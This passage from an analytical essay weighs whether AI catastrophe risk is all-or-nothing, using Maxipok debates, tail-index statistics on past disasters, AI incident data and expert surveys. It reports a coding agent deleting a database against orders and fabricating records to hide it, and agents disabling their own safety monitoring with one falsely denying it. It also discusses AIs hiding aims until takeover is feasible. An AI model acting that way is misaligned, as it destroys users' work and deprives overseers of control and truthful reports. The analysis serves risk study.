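Even if valorium exists, some groups might produce it while others didn't. If the producers controlled 30% of all resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. MacAskill and Assadi think such a division could last, because the distances between stars might make each territory easy to defend. Any share from 0% to 100% would then be possible, and small changes in who held power when space settlement began could change the result permanently. *Beyond Maxipok* accepts that a divided future could have a middling value but considers this outcome less likely, because groups could trade.

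The same forum commenter argues that dividing resources among very many groups would make futures more alike, since differences between groups would average out. The arithmetic partly supports this. If each group independently has a 50% chance of using its resources well, the share that ten equal groups use well could easily be anything from 20% to 80%. With 10,000 groups, it would almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. But raising each group's chance from 50% to 55% would raise the expected share by a tenth. Dichotomy rules out that kind of improvement, so averaging isn't enough to defend it.

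MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be certain of the facts or the moral theory that Dichotomy requires. Averaging a distribution that has two clusters with one that doesn't puts some probability in the middle. In the world-government example, someone with 50% confidence in Dichotomy should expect the lock-in to cost 2.5% of the future's value instead of 5%, which is still more than the 1% gain from removing the extinction risk. They should judge the world government worthwhile only if they are more than 80% confident in Dichotomy.

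That calculation assumes that a good future would be equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If it would be far more valuable under Dichotomy, even a small chance that Dichotomy is true could dominate the decision. MacAskill and Assadi think this might apply to the valorium argument, depending on how we compare value between moral theories. But the same reasoning would favour theories that assign still more extreme values, and the expected value could become undefined.

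### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy is false, if the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would instead justify a narrower rule, which is to prevent the end of any civilisation that began with humans. An AI that killed everyone might build such a civilisation itself, so this rule would give little reason to work on alignment.

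They also think it at least as likely as extinction that some values, institutions or distribution of power will become effectively permanent this century. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against stored originals. Temporary advantages could also become permanent. A dictator with ten years in power might use them to secure another 20, and in that time develop AI that could enforce the regime forever.

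### A weaker form of Dichotomy

In forum replies collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, and that Bostrom himself called it one "at best". A rule of thumb can fail in some cases and still be useful, so we should judge it by how often it is good advice compared with other rules. In his view, MacAskill and Assadi attacked an unusually strong version of Maxipok, one that depends on an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy.

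He finds a weaker claim much more plausible, which is that most of the things that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects that take us away from the best outcomes, would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

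The weaker claim can reverse what Maxipok implies about the world government. A 5% loss of expected value could come from a 5.6% chance that authoritarian control leaves the future only 10% as good, rather than from every future becoming 5% worse. The world government would then raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 1% to 5.6%, and Maxipok would correctly imply rejecting it. MacAskill and Assadi's example counts against Maxipok only if the damage is moderate and nearly certain.

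Much of their practical advice still applies too. They recommend postponing irreversible decisions, spreading power among the institutions that govern AI, and thinking carefully about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space before anyone settles these questions permanently. Under the weaker claim, most of this work reduces existential risk, so a follower of Maxipok should support it. Their case against strict Dichotomy also still holds, because a lasting division of resources could lead to a future of intermediate value. But it no longer follows that Maxipok often gives bad advice.

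MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt replies that they haven't shown that people pursuing these would do better than people following Maxipok. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. As another commenter notes, rival governments might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

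The weaker claim depends on a very broad meaning of "catastrophe". *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than today's world, full of joy and freedom. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of a pleasant future permanently stuck below 10% of its potential, and a 35% chance of a great one. The probability of existential catastrophe is 65% if the pleasant future counts as a catastrophe and 5% if it doesn't, so two people with the same expectations could report very different risks.

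## What do records of past disasters and AI incidents show?

Historians, insurers and governments have recorded enough wars, epidemics and accidents for researchers to estimate how much rarer these events become as they get larger. The records measure the severity of single incidents, not the overall outcome for humanity. For most kinds of disaster, the fitted tail index is below 1, so a handful of extreme events cause much of the total harm.

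### Wars and pandemics

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They treated the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths as the tail and fitted a curve that becomes a power law at high death tolls. The tail index was 0.67, or 0.63 when they scaled up past death tolls to match today's larger population. With an index of 0.63, wars ten times as deadly are only about four times as rare.

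Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. To test how much such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb refitted the curve to 100,000 random resamples of the data. The index was at least 1 in fewer than 0.5% of them.

A power law with an index below 1 has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the top of the scale. In their formula, a war that kills y of the world's H people counts as roughly −H × ln(1 − y/H) deaths. For ordinary wars this is almost exactly y, but killing half of humanity counts as 0.69H, and killing 99% counts as 4.6H. They fitted the curve to the stretched figures and converted the results back.

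The conversion creates a second peak, spread just below 100% of humanity killed. A capped power law would put that peak at exactly 100%. On the fitted curve, about 30% of the wars that killed more than half of humanity would kill more than 99%.

Wars with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied greatly, so a few decades without one is weak evidence that such wars have become less likely.

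*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) analyzes 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The paper estimates a tail index of 0.62, but only 25 epidemics were above its threshold of 200,000 deaths, and the standard error is large enough that the index could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7.

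The tail may not be a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) found that a log-normal curve fits the same epidemics equally well. When Corral fitted a power law, its index kept rising as he raised the minimum death toll for inclusion, as it would with log-normal data. Both curves are heavy-tailed, but they give very different probabilities for extreme epidemics. Under his power law, 1 in 71 epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people would kill more than 8 billion if the population were large enough, compared with about 1 in 1,800 under his log-normal curve.

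### Terrorism and cyberattacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-largest terrorist attack. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) tested whether 9/11 was an outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed 9/11, and fitted several tail distributions to random resamples of the rest. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large during the period, so 9/11 does not need a separate explanation.

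Clauset and Woodard report a power-law exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks with at least ten deaths. This exponent describes the probability density. The tail index, which describes the probability of exceeding a given death toll, is one lower, at 1.4. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times as rare, a much thinner tail than for wars. A log-normal curve again fits about as well.

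History can be a poor guide to rare human acts. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of someone in 1864 forecasting how many US presidents would be killed in office over the next 40 years. No president had yet been killed, so the record alone would have suggested zero. Assassins then killed three: Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley.

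Cyber losses have heavier tails than terrorism. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal records lost in each data breach and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies of cyber losses with indices of 0.6 to 0.7. But for hacks since 2014, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) could not distinguish a log-normal tail from a power law with a maximum. A breach can't expose more records than exist, and that maximum, in the tens of billions, isn't far above the largest breaches so far.

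The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), covers attacks and failures that hit several organisations at once. The researchers used an AI model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured each event by its number of victims, because insurance limits and deductibles hide the full losses. The tail index was 0.74.

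Henderson and colleagues then extended the curve far beyond the largest event in their data, the attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit. They estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen every 206 years on average and might cost $200 billion. The standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years, so it is little more than a guess. For the cost, they assume that losses rise in proportion to the number of victims.

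The curve appears to fit older data poorly. It predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit every 28 years. Assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion, Henderson and colleagues' record contains nine events at least that large between 1998 and 2026. Most of the losses in that record came before 2005, when self-spreading worms were common, so the frequency of large events seems to have changed with the technology.

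### Nuclear accidents and a possible second process

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946. It estimates a tail index of about 0.55 for damage in dollars after 1980. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused almost 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

Radiation releases have a more unusual pattern, with a large gap between the four largest accidents and the rest. Wheatley and colleagues measured releases on a scale where each step means ten times as much radiation. Accidents between 2 and 5 on this scale follow a power law in the amount released. The four largest (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym) are all between 7 and 8, and none are between 5 and 7, so each of the four released at least 100 times as much radiation as any smaller accident.

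Sornette calls events "dragon kings" if they are too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. To test for them, Wheatley and colleagues compared a single power law with a mixture that adds a separate cluster of very large releases. The mixture fitted significantly better (p = 0.04), and under it, each of the four largest accidents had at least a 94% chance of belonging to the separate cluster. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, one failure leads to another until nobody can control the accident.

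This is some of the best evidence that a technology can produce two clusters of harm, but it rests on only 15 accidents. The evidence is weaker for dollar damage, where the p-values were around 0.1 and Wheatley and colleagues kept the plain power law. One reason could be that the damage depends on where the radiation goes. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym were among the largest releases, but their financial damage was not proportional to the amount released. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) draws the firmer conclusion that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings.

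Before 1980, damage from nuclear accidents had a thin, exponential tail. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median damage fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety practices prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones, although operators may also have started to report more small accidents. Anyone who relied on the pre-1980 accidents would have greatly underestimated the chance of an accident as severe as Fukushima.

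The table compares the fitted indices.

| Type of event | Measure of severity | Tail index | How much rarer events become when ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Deaths | 0.63–0.67 | 4 to 5 times |
| Pandemics | Deaths | 0.62 | 4 times |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.4 | 25 times |
| Data breaches | Personal records lost | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Cyber events with several victims | Organisations affected | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
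| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Dollars | 0.55 | 3.5 times |

### Extending the curves to extinction

The economist Robin Hanson used curves like these to argue, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth. He added that a large disruption can cause a "social collapse", in which productivity falls far more than the initial damage would explain.

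Suppose deaths per war follow a power law with an index of 0.6, a minimum of 1,000 and a cap of 8 billion. The average war then kills 1.44 million people. Only about 1 war in 9,100 kills more than half of humanity, but those wars cause 55% of expected deaths. For terrorism, with an index of 1.4 and a minimum of ten deaths, attacks that large cause less than 0.02% of expected deaths. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on an index below 1, or very close to it.

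Using a power law fitted to past disasters to estimate the risk of extinction assumes that the curve continues far beyond the data. This assumption fails for earthquakes. The length of a fault limits the size of an earthquake, and no known fault could produce one that killed most people on Earth. The power law must therefore stop well short of extinction, even if it describes every earthquake so far.

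Wars have no equally obvious limit. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve, about 1 in 270 wars that kill the present-day equivalent of at least 500,000 people would kill more than half of humanity. Wars that passed the 500,000 mark began every 9.6 years on average, so the curve implies that a war kills more than half of humanity about every 2,600 years. The worst conflict in the record, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the world's population. The curve could still be right, because it gives a 46% chance that no war in the past 2,000 years would kill more than half of humanity.

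But ancient and modern wars may not follow the same distribution. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy couldn't have affected people in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world, and people now have weapons that could kill everyone. A record mostly of wars fought with swords and muskets may be a poor guide to nuclear war.

### Counting AI incidents

Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). These counts don't measure how large the incidents were.

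The MIT AI Incident Tracker gives each incident 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5, which cover direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten kinds, such as physical, financial and environmental. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents, involved malicious actors, and another 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

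This pattern doesn't establish a heavy tail, because the ratings are ordinal. They rank incidents without measuring the distance between levels. Suppose 100 incidents are rated 4 or higher, and ten of those are rated 5. These counts are consistent with a tail index of 1 if level 5 starts at ten times the loss of level 4, 0.5 if it starts at 100 times the loss, and 2 if it starts at about three times. The top level also has no upper limit, so a $1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss could both be rated 5.

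Giudici and colleagues therefore avoid treating the ratings as amounts. They measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels, using Lorenz zonoids, a multidimensional version of the curves economists use to chart inequality. Environmental harm has the highest concentration score, apparently because its ratings cluster at the low end. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity.

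The severity ratings are also uncertain. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently. To estimate a tail index for AI harm, researchers would need the number of deaths or the dollar losses from each incident, and a consistent rule for which incidents to include.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

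The number of AI incidents can rise without AI becoming less safe to use, because people are also using it much more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for AI systems, has tried to estimate the number of incidents relative to use. It built an index of incidents from press reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of use from measures such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting level and the use index to 19 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

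The finding that the ratio fell is fairly robust, since removing any one data source still leaves a fall of between 69% and 89%. The size of the fall is much less certain. The incident index mixes harms with blocked content and banned accounts, and businesses have little reason to publicise their own failures. In the only comparison that uses the same provider for both parts of the ratio, OpenAI's moderation actions per message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, whereas an 80% fall over two years would require about 55% a year.

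Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some recent lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

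They selected these examples, though, and did not measure the largest loss in each year. The record loss would also tend to grow with the number of incidents, even if the tail never changed. Under a power law with tail index a, the typical largest loss among n incidents is proportional to n^(1/a). If a is 0.7, 3.8 times as many incidents make the largest loss almost seven times as large.

AIUC has a commercial interest in both findings. A falling rate of incidents suggests that insurers can cover AI at a profit, and growing losses give businesses a reason to buy insurance. Several of the report's co-authors work for insurers or brokers. But Trout and colleagues are open about the weaknesses of the estimate and acknowledge that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss grew fivefold, the expected harm per use would stay the same.

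### Testing a single power law

Small disasters could reveal a lot about the chance of extinction if AI disasters of every size followed one power law. For each disaster large enough to kill all 8 billion people, the expected number that kill at least 1,000 is

(8 billion / 1,000)^a = 8,000,000^a.

Under a single power law with a tail index of 0.6, similar to the estimates for wars and pandemics, there would be about 13,900 disasters with at least 1,000 deaths for every one that caused extinction. Someone who accepts this power law and believes that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction in some period should therefore also expect 3% of 13,900, or more than 400, disasters with at least 1,000 deaths in the same period.

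We can also use the absence of such disasters to put an upper bound on the chance of extinction. If the expected number of disasters in a period were three, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. After a comparable period without any, we can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the expected number is below three. Dividing three by 13,900 gives an upper bound of about 0.02% per period.

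The result is extremely sensitive to the tail index.

| Tail index | Disasters with at least 1,000 deaths per extinction | Number to expect if extinction has a 3% chance | Upper bound on extinction if none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53 | 1.6 | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 577 | 17 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 85 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 13,900 | 416 | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 67,900 | 2,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 8 million | 240,000 | 0.00004% |

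Nobody has measured the power-law index for deaths from AI. If it is 0.25, a 3% chance of extinction would still leave a 20% chance of seeing no disaster with 1,000 deaths, so a quiet period would be quite compatible with that risk. If the index is 0.5 or above, a quiet period would be very strong evidence against a 3% risk, as long as a single power law holds.

The bound also holds only if the future period is comparable to the past one. If people use AI 20 times as much and the rate of disasters per use stays the same, the bound at an index of 0.6 rises from 0.02% to about 0.4%. New capabilities are a bigger problem, because they could change the curve itself. According to Trout and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Incidents from 2023 to 2025 can't show how much harm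 a system with that ability might do.

A takeover could have a separate cause with its own probability. The inference would then fail, because the bound applies only to the process that causes the smaller disasters.

The test can still check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and expects almost no disasters that kill thousands can't also believe in a single power law with an index of 0.6. They have to assume a much heavier tail or a separate process, and they should be able to explain why.

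### Have smaller failures come first?

Under a single power law, small disasters usually come before large ones. With an index of 0.6, the first disaster to kill at least 1,000 people has only a 1.6% chance of killing more than a million. If harm is all-or-nothing, a catastrophe could happen without any smaller disasters before it, especially if capable AI systems wait to act until they expect to succeed.

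AI agents have already caused many small failures. Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a database after its user had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

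The most serious of these incidents known to have affected a government was in Australia. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

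In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These were accidents if the agents were only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but they look more like early, failed attempts to escape control if the agents had hidden aims of their own.

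If harm from AI falls along a continuous range, we should expect many small failures like these. They conflict with the strictest all-or-nothing view, in which nobody sees any misbehaviour before the catastrophe. But they also fit the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect weaker systems to cause smaller disasters before a superintelligence kills everyone.

How much such incidents support the continuous view depends on which rival it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing them by now was 95% under the continuous view, 90% under a view like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, and only 10% under the strictest all-or-nothing view. Someone who started out equally confident in the continuous view and the strictest all-or-nothing view should raise their confidence in the continuous view from 50% to about 90%. If the rival was instead the view like that of Yudkowsky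 and Soares, their confidence should rise only to about 51%.

The published cases also include only misbehaviour that OpenAI detected and chose to disclose. A system that successfully hid its aims would not be among them, so we can't use this record of failed or clumsy attempts to estimate how many systems, if any, are waiting for a chance to act.

One much deadlier case is in dispute. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

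Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

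Counting the strike as an AI incident could greatly change estimates of the tail. If a database contained nine AI incidents that had each killed two people, the standard estimate of the tail index for a power law starting at one death would be 1.44. Adding a single incident with 120 deaths would lower it to 0.91, and the average harm under a curve with no upper limit would go from finite to infinite.

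A clear finding that AI was at fault for a targeting error in a war that people chose to fight would be evidence that AI can contribute to many deaths at once. But it would not help predict whether an AI system would try to take control, or how many people would survive if it succeeded.

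## What shape do experts' own forecasts have?

No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity, so any probability for harm on that scale has to rely on judgment. Most surveys ask experts only for the chance of catastrophe, which doesn't reveal the shape of their forecasts. A few ask experts to divide their probability among several levels of harm, or to give probabilities for two thresholds, such as the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone.

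### Harm over the next five years

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ran a Delphi study with three rounds in late 2025, so participants saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and could revise their own. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030, assuming that companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks.

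| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The scale had eight more columns, for harms such as lost privacy and damage to democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, participants had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

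For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying that could cause mass harm.

If the experts had seen this risk as all-or-nothing, they would have put the other 78.5 points on "negligible", and the mean severity would have been 1.86 rather than the actual 3.49. The table shows the same comparison for the five risks with the highest mean severity.

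| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | Mean severity | Mean severity if all-or-nothing | Average level of the other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 3.49 | 1.86 | 3.1 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 3.49 | 1.84 | 3.1 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 3.47 | 1.72 | 3.1 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 3.49 | 1.66 | 3.2 |
| False information | 12.8% | 3.44 | 1.51 | 3.2 |

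The mean for dangerous capabilities could have reached 3.49 only if at least 42 of every 100 points went to "substantial" or "severe" harm.

These experts don't expect the total harm from each risk to be either negligible or catastrophic, but some of the weight they put on the middle levels reflects harm that has already happened. One participant gave no points to "minor" harm because of documented suicides involving chatbots. Even someone with an all-or-nothing view of takeover would put points on the middle levels for fraud, accidents and cyberattacks.

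Another participant, rating the risk that AI pursues its own goals, expected many narrow systems within five years, each causing limited damage. This expert therefore gave a less polarised forecast than they would have for a single superintelligence, which they thought could have a "more binary outcome".

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the tails. Median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply over how many points to give "catastrophic". They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime.

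The experts also expected precautions to have the most effect on the most severe outcomes. In a second scenario, which assumed cost-effective safety measures, the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, while the mean severity of the 24 risks fell by about half a level or less.

### What five levels can hide

The levels in the Delphi study vary widely in size. "Substantial" covers a factor of about 100 in deaths, and "severe" a factor of about 10,000. Suppose someone thinks a disaster is certain and that its death toll is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 death and 8 billion deaths. They would put about 20 points on "substantial" and about 40 each on "severe" and "catastrophic". Their forecast would seem weighted towards the worst outcomes only because the upper levels are wider.

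The top level covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. If the chance of more than a million deaths is 21.5%, and deaths beyond that follow a capped power law with a tail index of 0.6, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. With an index of 0.25 it is 2.3%, and if every such disaster killed everyone it would be 21.5%. All three possibilities are consistent with the same 21.5% forecast for the top level.

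A disaster can also reach the top level without killing anyone, by causing $100 billion in losses, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. Saeri and colleagues raised this threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Someone who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic", and if many chose "catastrophic", the top level would look more likely than they thought it was.

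### The long-run outcome for humanity

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports a survey about a much longer period. In 2022, AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. On average, they gave 24% to "extremely good", 26% to "on balance good", 18% to "more or less neutral", 17% to "on balance bad" and 14% to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

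The three middle categories received 61% of the probability, and there is no second peak at the bad end. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents, almost four times as many as before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The average for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the combined average for the two extremes fell slightly. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

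The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, well below the average, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. In 2022, 9% of respondents put the chance of such outcomes at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. Those respondents contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 average.

Averaging forecasts can produce two peaks even if no individual forecast has two, or merge them into one peak even if every forecast has two. The table shows both cases, each with two invented forecasters.

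| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Average of Ana and Ben** | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Carla | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Dev | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| **Average of Carla and Dev** | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

An average of experts' forecasts can have a different shape from each expert's own forecast. For example, two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, each make a forecast with a single peak, but Ana expects a good future and Ben expects a bad one. The average of their forecasts has two peaks, only because they disagree. Two others, Carla and Dev, each forecast two separate clusters of outcomes, but their clusters are in different places, so their average has one broad peak in the middle.

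The averages from 2022 therefore can't show what shape individual researchers had in mind, but individual answers from 2023 are a little more informative. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremes. Among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least a 5% chance on extremely good ones. Most respondents, unlike Ana and Ben, therefore ruled out neither extreme, but they may still have thought a middling outcome most likely.

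The categories are also vague. An AI researcher might call a pleasant future that achieved 1% of what was possible "on balance good", while MacAskill and Assadi would place its value near zero. The "extremely bad" category is clearer. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. They take this as a sign that most of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" was for outcomes of that kind.

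### A tail index from two questions

If we assume that harm follows a power law, we can calculate its tail index from the probabilities of two levels of harm. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause human extinction.

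Human extinction would involve ten times as many deaths as the loss of 10% of humanity. Under a power law, multiplying the deaths by ten divides the probability by 10^a, so the tail index a is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the larger forecast probability to the smaller. The tournament included the same questions about nuclear war.

| Cause and group | More than 10% of people die | Extinction | Ratio | Implied tail index |
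|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 4 | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 15 | 1.16 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 1.73 |

Superforecasters thought that nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Both groups evidently thought an AI catastrophe would be harder to survive than a nuclear one. That fits the argument that a hostile AI, unlike a nuclear war, could go on to kill the survivors.

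Under the strictest all-or-nothing view, the two answers for AI would be equal, giving a ratio of 1 and an index of 0. Neither group's medians are close to this. By the experts' figures, humanity would survive three out of four AI catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of all people.

But the same two numbers fit both a heavy tail and two clusters. If the experts had a capped power law in mind, their 12% would divide into a 7.4% chance that AI kills between 10% and 50% of people, a 1.6% chance that it kills more than half but not everyone, and a 3% chance of extinction. They might equally have pictured a 9% chance of a disaster that kills 15% of people and a 3% chance of extinction, with nothing in between. Both distributions give an index of 0.60.

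The similarity to the index of 0.63–0.67 for past wars is also weak evidence that AI disasters would follow the same curve. The war index describes conflicts across a very wide range of sizes, whereas the forecasts cover only disasters that kill between a tenth of humanity and all of it.

The estimates are imprecise too. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median chance of extinction. If we keep the other median at 12%, the index could be as low as 0.08, which is close to all-or-nothing, or as high as 1.39. For superforecasters, the interval of 0.10% to 0.75% gives an index between 0.45 and 1.33.

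Medians cause a further problem, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| | More than 10% of people die | Extinction | Own tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 12% | 0.1% | 2.08 |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 3% | 1 |
| **Median answer** | 12% | 3% | 0.60 from the two medians |

The medians match the tournament's, but nobody in the group has a tail index near 0.60. One expert sees AI catastrophe as strictly all-or-nothing, and another thinks extinction is extremely unlikely even if a tenth of humanity dies. To find out which shapes experts have in mind, we would need to calculate each person's index before combining them.

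### Smaller disasters in the same forecasts

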